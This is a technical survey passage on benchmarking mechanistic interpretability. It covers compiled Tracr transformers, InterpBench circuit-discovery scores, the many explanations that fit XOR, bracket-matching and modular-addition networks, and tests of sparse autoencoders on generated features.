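The main example of Lindner and colleagues computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
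| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that prevs selects | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

### From program to weights

The Tracr compiler first builds a graph of which of a program's variables depend on which. It then lists every value each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. Next, it converts each instruction separately, using hand-designed blocks. Elementwise instructions become feed-forward layers, and each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. Tracr arranges the blocks in layers so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on, and reserves separate dimensions of the token vectors for each variable. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

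The example needs 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token's identity, its position and a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Tracr's transformers alternate attention and feed-forward layers and always start with attention, so this one has two layers that do nothing.

| Layer | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | – | – |
| Feed-forward 1 | token identity | is_x |
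| Attention 2 | positions, is_x | frac_prevs |
| Feed-forward 2 | – | – |

An attention head can't give a token zero weight, because the softmax function turns its scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Tracr therefore gives selected tokens a score of 100 and the others 0, so each selected token gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of an unselected one. At position 3, the three selected tokens get a weight of ⅓ each, and the head returns ⅓ × (1 + 0 + 0) = ⅓. If a program selects nothing, nearly all the weight goes to a special start token, which has a score of 50.

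Counting the input and output, the model has six components and 15 possible connections from an earlier component to a later one. The table shows that four of these connections are in the circuit: input to feed-forward 1, input to attention 2, feed-forward 1 to attention 2, and attention 2 to output.

### Scoring a discovered circuit

The best-known discovery method, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. For each connection, it replaces the signal with the one that a different input would have produced. If this changes the model's output by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection.

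Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all these replacements at once. It multiplies the change in each signal by the gradient, much as gradient-times-input does for input features. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points along a path, as integrated gradients does. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the model it can switch off without harming performance. One version switches off whole components and another single connections.

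Each method can return a larger or smaller circuit, depending on its settings, so a fair score has to cover the whole range. Suppose four of 15 candidate connections are true, and a method ranks three of them first, then two false ones, then the fourth true one. The top four connections include three true ones and one false one, while the top six include all four true ones and two false ones. The ROC curve plots the share of true connections found against the share of false ones included as the circuit grows. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. In this example, 42 of the 44 possible pairs of one true and one false connection are in the right order, so the area is 0.95. Guessing would give about 0.5.

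A high area under the ROC curve can be misleading when the circuit is a small part of the model. For example, if 57 of a model's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, a method that ranks 57 false connections first and all the true ones next still scores 0.94. A researcher who kept the top 57 would have only false connections.

### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Compiled circuits are comparatively easy to find. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled transformers and on trained ones with the same circuits. In all but five tasks, its area under the curve for detecting connections was at least as large on the compiled version. In earlier tests on a few tasks, some of them compiled, ACDC and subnetwork probing performed about equally well.

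Compiled weights are so regular that a network can learn to recover programs from them. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a larger transformer to recover each program from its weights. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of the recovered programs computed the same function as the original, though only 26% matched it exactly. Some differences are harmless, such as taking the absolute value of a count that is never negative. But the decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles. They also list as an obstacle to practical use that compiled weights are sparse while trained weights are dense.

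Compiled models differ from trained ones in more than sparsity. Each variable in a compiled model has its own dimensions, so a researcher can read its value directly from the token vectors, and the model contains nothing that the program doesn't need. Lindner and colleagues point out that a discovery method could exploit this regularity or rely on something that only trained models have. RASP also can't express everything that language models do. Its programs produce definite outputs, whereas components of a language model often just make some next words more likely and others less likely.

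Rotating the token vectors would hide the alignment without changing the computation. Lindner and colleagues instead tried compressing the vectors into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix that every layer uses to read from and write to the shorter vectors, and kept the other weights fixed. The training penalised errors in the final output and in each layer's output.

The transformer compiled from the example program shrank from 14 dimensions to six with almost no loss of accuracy. With eight dimensions, the variables that matter (whether the token is "x", is_x and frac_prevs) mostly kept their own dimensions. The identities of the other symbols disappeared, since the program never uses them. The position variables took overlapping directions, a case of superposition in which the researchers knew exactly which features overlapped.

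Compression worked less well for a program that sorts numbers. The program finds each number's target position by counting the smaller numbers, then moves the number there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original. The original compiled model stores a target position as a row of zeros with a single 1, while the compressed model seems to store it as one number. Because compression changed the mechanism, the program was no longer an exact ground truth for how the model works. Gupta and colleagues add that compression leaves the model's structure unchanged, and any component that was entirely zero remains so.

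### Training a transformer to follow a circuit

For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer to match the compiled one layer by layer. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled one usually has one or two. The researchers pair each compiled head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, which leaves some of the new heads outside the circuit.

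The training combines three losses, two of which involve swapping in an activation from another input:

| Loss | Component swapped | Output the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | One in the circuit | The compiled model's output after the matching swap |
| Strictness | One outside the circuit | The correct output for the original input |
| Behaviour | None | The correct output for the original input |

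The first and third losses come from an existing method, interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss because the other two never test the components outside the circuit. For example, suppose the circuit has one component, A, which computes 3x + 2, and the trained network adds up three components:

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x

B and C cancel, so the network's output is always correct. At x = 1 the output is 5. If A takes its value from x = 4 instead, the output is 14, as the circuit predicts, so the interchange loss is zero. But if B takes its value from x = 4, the output rises from 5 to 8, even though B is supposed to have no effect. The strictness loss penalises this change.

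The same problem appeared in the experiments. Without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often affected the output. With it, most had no effect in the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues studied in detail. The largest effect was in the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, where swapping one outside component changed 9% of the outputs. In a model that copies its input, one component inside the circuit had no measurable effect, so a discovery method would be penalized for reasonably leaving it out.

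The full benchmark has 85 transformers based on RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from the TracrBench collection. An 86th model performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Ann and Bob met, Ann gave the book to" with "Bob". Its circuit simplifies one that other researchers had found in GPT-2. One component finds the repeated name, a second passes this information on, and a third raises the scores of all the other names. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to a whole layer.

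### Which discovery methods did best

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models. They report the chance that ACDC's area on one randomly chosen model exceeds another method's area on a second randomly chosen model, where 0.5 would mean no difference. This chance was 0.91 against EAP, 0.74 against subnetwork probing on components, 0.56 against EAP-IG and 0.54 against subnetwork probing on connections. The difference from EAP-IG was not statistically significant.

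Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the five methods on 16 models, 15 from InterpBench and one they trained themselves. They also measured precision (the share of returned connections that are true) and recall (the share of true connections returned) for circuits no larger than the real one. The table gives medians.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Precision | Recall |
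|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

ACDC and EAP-IG led in both studies, but plain EAP rose from last place to third. The two studies used different sets of models, so a ranking on 16 small transformers may depend a good deal on which models are chosen. The ranking also depends on how the researcher draws the curve. When Tan and colleagues used ten fixed circuit sizes instead of every possible threshold, EAP-IG had the highest median.

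Every method missed about 40% or more of the true connections when it could return only as many connections as the true circuit contains. The areas under the curve still look excellent, but they overstate performance most when true connections are rare, and the median circuit contains just 5.7% of a model's connections.

Tan and colleagues also trained a graph neural network on known circuits to predict new ones. Its median area was 0.945, but its precision and recall were lower than those of ACDC and both versions of EAP. Because known circuits are used here for both training and testing, it is important to keep programs similar to the training programs out of the test set, which Tan and colleagues did with five similarity checks.

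Sparse autoencoders can find circuits in GPT-2 Small in seconds, where ACDC can take hours. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) train one on the outputs of attention heads for ten short texts. Some of the texts require the circuit, and the others are similar but have no correct continuation. For each head, they record which latent is most active on each text. A head counts as part of the circuit if many of its recorded latents appear only for texts that require the circuit.

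On three tasks, this method had a larger area than ACDC and subnetwork probing, except that ACDC did better on the connections in one task. However, these tests used circuits worked out by hand as the right answers. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the hand-made circuit has 26 heads and O'Neill and Bui's has 40. The full model scores the correct name 3.55 higher than the wrong one. With only the 40 heads intact, the difference is 3.62, and with only the 26 it is 4.11. The larger circuit therefore matches the model better by this measure, although its extra heads count as errors in the test.

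Gupta and colleagues give more reason to doubt the circuit identified by hand in GPT-2 Small. When they swapped the model's components one at a time, some outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the first feed-forward layer changed the output 99.9% of the time, but the researchers who found the circuit hadn't studied that layer.

### What the models cost

Training one InterpBench model usually takes one to eight hours on a single workstation GPU, which is little compute by the field's standards. Getting the training to work is harder. Gupta and colleagues set the weight of the strictness loss separately for each task, from 0.4 to 10 times the weight of the other two losses. In their tests, too little weight left components outside the circuit active, and too much made the circuit less accurate.

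Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 more programs from TracrBench using the same procedure. The trained transformers failed to reproduce the program's behaviour in 21 cases, and one program didn't compile within the time limit, which left eight usable models. Transformers are probably easier to train on simple programs, so a benchmark that includes only the successful models will probably underrepresent complicated circuits.

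InterpBench is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 of its models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. Many of the tasks apply one function, such as a cube or a sine, to every number in a list, and a single feed-forward layer can do any of them. A method that handles one such circuit will probably handle them all, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence for the method.

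### Are the trained models natural?

An obvious objection to InterpBench is that forcing a network to follow a circuit may produce a network that ordinary training never would. Without that constraint, a transformer trained on the same task might learn any of several valid circuits, and nothing in its training would stop its other components from affecting the output.

Gupta and colleagues reply with two comparisons. For the "x" task, they measured how much one layer's weight distribution diverged from that of an ordinarily trained model. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the InterpBench version. They also removed whatever ACDC rejected at a range of thresholds and recorded how accuracy changed. Across five tasks, the accuracy changes in InterpBench-style models had a correlation of 0.80 with those in ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models.

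The second comparison is better evidence because the correlation reflects how the models behave under a discovery method. A distribution of weights doesn't show how the weights are arranged, and it would probably look similar for most networks trained by gradient descent from a random start. Models trained without the strictness loss scored slightly higher, at 0.86, which may mean that silencing the outside components makes a model a little less natural. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret.

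A more serious problem is that the known circuit may be incomplete. In the main models, the strictness loss swaps one component outside the circuit at a time, so it could miss a pair in which each compensates when the other is swapped. Gupta and colleagues tested this indirectly by replacing all activations outside the circuit with their averages at the same time. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks then ranged from 63% to 100%. In the "x" task, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 16% were off by more than 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

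Gupta and colleagues respond that replacing so many activations at once puts any network, even an ordinary one, in an unfamiliar state. This is reasonable, but replacing a component that never varied with its average would change nothing, so some of the components outside the circuit must vary. When they later added 69 models, they changed the training to swap a random selection of outside components together, which discourages these components from compensating for each other. In the original "x" model, the official circuit would fail the usual test of reproducing the model's performance on its own. A discovery method that returned a few extra connections on this model would score lower, even if the model does use them.

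## Small networks where several explanations fit

A transformer compiled from a program comes with one reference circuit, which ordinary training does not provide. On three small tasks, researchers have found either one network that several explanations fit equally well or several networks that compute the same known function in different ways.

### Every explanation of an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues chose XOR because a network small enough to search exhaustively can compute it. Their network had two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it in two orders, which correspond to two ways researchers usually work.

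The circuit-first search keeps every subnetwork that gets all the outputs right on its own. It then tests whether each of these circuits can be read as a set of logic gates. A reading sets a threshold for each unit, so that activations above it count as 1 and those below it as 0. The reading passes if each unit's values match the output of some logic gate applied to the values of the units that feed it.

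The algorithm-first search starts from a Boolean formula for XOR and looks for units that could hold its intermediate values. It tests each placement by making matching swaps in the network and the formula, like those used to train the InterpBench models. A placement passes only if the network and the formula agree for every pair of inputs.

| Criterion | What passed in one XOR network |
|---|---|
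| The circuit alone gives every correct output | 85 circuits |
| Logic gates fit all the activations in the circuit | About 536 readings per circuit, 45,543 in total |
| Every swap has the effect the formula predicts | 159 placements of just two formulas |

A second XOR network had 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 readings in total. One of these circuits has units P and Q in the first layer and R and S in the second. In one set of readings, P means "not both inputs are 1", Q means "neither input is 1", R means "if P then Q", and S means "P or Q".

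| Input | P | Q | R | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last step fits both "not R", which ignores S, and "S and not R". These formulas disagree only when R and S are both 0, which no input produces. The circuit has 24 valid readings. In half of them, P means "neither" instead of "not both", because P's activation differs for inputs with zero, one and two ones, and moving the threshold from −0.003 to 0.321 groups these inputs differently.

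For the same network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and four passed the swap test, in 12 placements. This count is too high because the four formulas form two pairs that differ only in their labels. In one pair, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" use the same units, and exchanging the labels 0 and 1 on the intermediate values turns one into the other. The other pair is related in the same way, so the search found two distinct formulas in six placements. More than one explanation still fits the network, but the large totals elsewhere may also include some explanations that differ only in their labels.

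As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues had to skip the denser circuits.

Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because computing more gates leaves fewer units unused. Other changes to training helped less. Training to a very low error modestly reduced the number of formulas that passed, but not the number of placements per formula. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks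 that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

### Balanced brackets

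In a Dyck language, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The bounded version limits how deeply brackets can nest. To predict a closing bracket, a model needs the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. A programmer would keep the unmatched opening brackets on a stack, and earlier researchers had reported attention heads that seemed to do something similar by attending to the last unmatched bracket.

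Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, derived what attention actually has to do. They study two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. A matched pair of brackets has no bearing on what comes next, so its two contributions to the second layer's attention should cancel:

e^(s₁)v₁ + e^(s₂)v₂ = 0

Here s₁ and s₂ are the attention scores of the opening and closing brackets, and v₁ and v₂ are the vectors they pass on. A normalisation step after attention removes the overall scale, so the scores needn't have a particular sum. The equation requires v₂ = −e^(s₁−s₂)v₁. Since v₁ and v₂ don't depend on which bracket is attending, s₁ − s₂ can't either. If one closing bracket gives the pair scores of 2 and 1, another may give them 5 and 4, but not 5 and 5.

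Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a network of this kind must meet it to predict optimally at every length. If the pair left any remainder, inserting the pair thousands of times would drown out the information about the last unmatched bracket. They also prove that when the condition holds, a suitable choice of the other weights makes the network optimal. For strings of limited length, they prove an approximate version in which the remainder must be small, with a tighter bound for longer strings.

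Many attention patterns meet the condition. Uniform attention is one of them, because all its scores are equal and every difference is zero. A transformer that attends equally to everything can therefore solve the task, with its feed-forward layers doing the remaining computation. In experiments, such models exceeded 99% accuracy.

To see what ordinary training produces, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with two bracket types, nested up to four levels deep. All reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also varied between networks with different random starting weights. For one test string, the summed squared difference between networks' patterns averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for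 purely random patterns. In one design with the restricted first layer, the average fell to 0.24, so the architecture can remove much of the variation. Even with that restriction, changing the learning rate or the way the first layer encoded brackets produced visibly different patterns.

Some of the variation may arise because the networks compute different functions, rather than the same function in different ways. The networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, so they had not fully learned the rule. Accuracy on long strings improved when Wen and colleagues penalised networks for changing their predictions when matched brackets were added at the front. The proof about uniform attention doesn't have this problem, because it concerns networks that solve the task at any length.

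These results count against methods that inspect one component at a time. An attention map without a stack pattern doesn't show that the network fails to track nesting, and a tidy map can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy bracket strings and found heads that attended only to closing brackets, a pattern that doesn't explain the copying. The networks could copy by passing each token through without attention. Inspecting a single weight matrix can mislead too. Wen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one can prune a large enough random transformer in two ways that leave a chosen matrix identical but make the whole network compute different functions. They add that these results don't rule out analyzing the whole circuit.

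### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. It places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. It then adds the angles with the school identities:

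cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Each candidate answer c gets the score cos w(a + b − c), which equals 1 when c is correct. On a single circle, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles with different values of w, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

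Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from those scores seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and described another, the pizza, in a similar transformer with fixed, uniform attention. They used addition modulo 59. The pizza also starts with points on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on the line at angle w(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The network then has to double the angle. Absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLUs can easily compute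 absolute values. (The trained network used a more complicated version of the same trick.) The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is missing from the clock. On a 12-hour dial, with four pairs that all add up to 6, the correct answer gets these scores:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 + 6 | 1 | 0 |

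The pizza algorithm fails on 0 + 6 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its centre. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues compared the gradients of an output score with respect to the two input points. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the points, so the two gradients match. The clock algorithm multiplies their coordinates, so the effect of moving one point depends on the position of the other. The average cosine similarity between the gradients was 99% in the network with uniform attention and 33% in the ordinary one. A second measure is the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of its variation across all pairs. This should be low for the pizza algorithm, and it was 0.17 in the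 network with uniform attention and 0.85 in the ordinary one.

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the first network to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores. The clock formula, though wrong, explained 75%. A researcher who hadn't considered the pizza formula might well have accepted the clock formula as a decent approximation.

Which of the two algorithms a network learned depended on its width and on how much its attention could vary with the input. Some networks may use both at once. Many trained networks fit neither neatly, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles clean enough to pass the researchers' cutoff.

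### Equivalence at a coarser level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the competing explanations of modular addition describe a single mechanism in different detail. They compare what the networks do to using the Chinese remainder theorem to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive integer below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each unit responds to a group of possible answers that sit close together on one of the circles, and combining several circles leaves one answer. They show that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all fit this template, and that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

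In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and doubt that the clock occurs in practice. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained and looked at the inputs to the hidden units belonging to one circle. A clock should produce a ring at this stage, because it has already added the angles. Both networks instead produced the filled disc expected of a pizza, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance.

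This is strong evidence against a simple division into two algorithms, though the difference in gradients may still be real. Two networks can have the same disc but different gradients, because the disc describes the pairs of numbers the network receives, while a gradient measures what happens when a point moves off its place on the circle to a position that doesn't correspond to any number.

Anyone scoring a method still has to choose a level of description. If a method returns "clock" for a pizza network, it is right at the level McCracken and colleagues use but wrong at the level Zhong and colleagues use. The scorer has to make this choice in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if two networks count as equivalent whenever they match at some level of description, then all networks with the same function are equivalent. "It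 computes XOR" would then be a full explanation of any XOR network.

A similar problem affects scores that count how many connections a method's circuit shares with a reference circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but can replace each other. A method that returned one of these circuits when the reference was another would score lower despite giving a valid answer.

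### Deciding by intervention or by the weights

Interventions can sometimes separate explanations that fit all the ordinary data. An experimenter could run the XOR circuit on the input (1, 0) and overwrite S with its value from (1, 1), so that R and S are both 0. "Not R" predicts an output of 1, and "S and not R" predicts 0, so the result would rule out at least one of them.

But the network never enters that state by itself, so its behaviour there may not settle how it normally works. Méloux and colleagues mention a related dispute over interventions that may activate otherwise dormant pathways. In their example, even a full set of swaps left two distinct formulas. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for each component it leaves out. This would probably eliminate many candidates, but they don't show that only one would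 remain. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out in their experiments.

The weights determine the result of every possible intervention, so in principle they contain all the evidence, but researchers still disagree about how to describe networks trained on modular addition. Nanda and colleagues, who had every weight, found that products of sines and cosines fitted most hidden units well. McCracken and colleagues, looking at the same kind of network, describe each first-layer unit as a sum of one wave in a and one in b, the two numbers being added. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the first is of the units' outputs after the ReLU and the second is of their inputs, and a ReLU applied to such a sum can produce something close to a product. If both are accurate, a scorer who accepted only one would be testing whether a method follows a particular convention for describing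 units.

### Usefulness without uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation only needs to predict or control the network's behaviour. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. On this view, a benchmark should accept any explanation that does either.

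This is reasonable, but the benchmark's designer must then say what the job is, and explanations that are equally good for one job may not be for another. The clock and the pizza both predict the right answer to every sum, but only the pizza explains which sums are most fragile, those whose two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues cut their pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. An engineer planning to prune a network would therefore need to know whether it used the clock or the pizza.

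## Generated features as a test of sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study XOR or modular addition still disagree about which description of a trained network is correct. People who test sparse autoencoders can avoid that dispute by generating activations from features they chose in advance. The results of such tests matter only if real networks also store features as overlapping directions. A very small model gave the first clear demonstration that a network can do this.

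### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of feature strengths a through a narrow layer h and then recover it:

h = Wa

a′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Training minimises the squared error in a′, giving more weight to the more important features.

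Without the ReLU, the best a network can do is keep the most important features, one per dimension, and drop the rest. With the ReLU, rare features can share a dimension. Two features fit into one dimension if they point in opposite directions, so that W = (1, −1):

| Strengths | h | Before the ReLU | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0 | 0.7 | 0.7, −0.7 | 0.7, 0 |
| 0, 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7, 0.7 | 0, 0.7 |
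| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.2, 0 |

Recovery fails only when both features are active. If each is independently active on 5% of inputs, both are active on 0.25%. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), the share of the features' variance that a ReLU decoder recovers approaches 1 as the features get rarer, while a linear decoder never recovers more than half.

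With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement depends on sparsity. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the others. When each is zero 80% of the time, it stores four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts 0.81 from the readings of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and training sets a slightly negative bias that reduces the positive ones.

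The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that features that always occur together end up at right angles if there is room, and side by side if there isn't. When there is very little room, they merge into a single direction. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

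### The autoencoder's loss

Tests on generated data also compute activations as h = Wa, but the researcher picks the feature directions f instead of training them. The autoencoder receives only h. It computes its latents z, then adds up one learned direction d for each latent:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Training adjusts E, c, b and the directions d, which have length 1. Ideally, each d ends up matching one f.

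The first term of the loss, reconstruction error, can't identify the true directions by itself. Suppose four features lie in a plane as two opposite pairs, along the horizontal and vertical axes. Four latents along those axes reconstruct every activation exactly, but so do four latents along the diagonals or at any other rotation. Only a preference for few active latents can single out the true directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the true directions are the only optimum when features are extremely sparse. But its loss omits the sparsity penalty, and for ReLU latents the rotated example seems to contradict the theorem.

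They also show that an autoencoder can misread features even when its weights are the true directions. If two opposite features have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, the latents read 0.2 and 0. No method could do better, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. In their second example, three features are 120° apart and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the latents read 0.3, 0 and 0. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, and a better method could at least have found those, so part of the error comes from the encoder.

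Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways:

| Design | How it limits the active latents |
|---|---|
| Standard | A penalty on total activity, as above |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest latents for each activation |
| BatchTopK | Keeps k latents per activation on average |
| JumpReLU | Switches each latent off below a learned threshold |
| Matryoshka | Usually works like BatchTopK, but smaller groups of latents must also reconstruct the activation by themselves |
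| Matching Pursuit | Picks k latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over |

### Wrong dictionaries with a lower loss

Suppose one feature stands for "animal" (direction P) and another for "dog" (direction C). The directions are at right angles, both strengths are 1, and C is active only when P is. The activation is then either P or P + C. Compare the true dictionary with one that has a latent for "animal plus dog":

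| Activation | Latents P and C | Latents P and (P + C)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 active, total activity 1 | 1 active, total activity 1 |
| P + C | 2 active, total activity 2 | 1 active, total activity 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, but the second lowers the loss by 0.59λ for every dog. A linear encoder can implement the second dictionary by computing the first latent as P minus C, which is 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. The "animal" latent then has exactly the right direction but doesn't activate for dogs. Researchers call this absorption, and Chanin and colleagues reported it in autoencoders trained on language models in 2024. Absorption depends on the hierarchy, because if C also occurred alone, the second dictionary could reconstruct it only by subtracting P, and latents can't be negative.

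A similar calculation shows what happens when too few latents may be active. Take two features at right angles, each with strength 1, and an autoencoder that may use only one latent at a time. Each feature occurs alone with probability q, and both occur together with probability r. With the true directions, the autoencoder makes an error only when both occur, because it has to leave one out. Now tilt each latent towards the other by an angle θ. The average squared error becomes

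q(1 − cos 2θ) + r(1 − sin 2θ)

The error equals r at θ = 0 and falls as soon as θ increases, so the true dictionary is not even a local optimum. The error is lowest when tan 2θ = r/q. If each feature is active on 20% of inputs and both are active on 10%, the best tilt is 22.5°, which cuts the error from 0.1 to 0.059. If the features are independent at the same 20% rate, the best tilt is only 7°, so correlation makes the mixing worse.

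*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proves a general version of this result and tests it on generated data. In one experiment, an average of two out of five features were active at a time, and one feature was correlated with the other four. The researchers started a BatchTopK autoencoder at the true dictionary and allowed it 1.8 active latents instead of 2. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the correlated feature, which was negative when the correlation was negative. These four latents did not mix with each other, unlike the independent features in the calculation above, which leaves out the autoencoder's bias terms.

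In a larger experiment, 11 of 50 features were active on average. An autoencoder limited to 5 active latents learned directions that mixed features and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and such a plot would lead them to reject the true dictionary.

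Too many active latents cause a different problem. If both latents can be active at once and there is no penalty, they can tilt away from each other by any angle below 45° and still reconstruct every combination of the two features exactly, so the loss does not favour the true directions. In the 50-feature experiment, an autoencoder with 18 active latents still learned many features correctly, whereas with 5 every latent was affected. Lowering the limit from 20 to 11 during training led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not.

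### SynthSAEBench

The same two researchers built *SynthSAEBench* to test these problems together on a larger scale. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Base firing probabilities range from 0.05% for the rarest feature to 40% for the most common. Hierarchies include 10,880 of the features. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, at most one child of each parent can be active at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The benchmark also adds weaker random correlations among the features. The feature directions are nearly random, and the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

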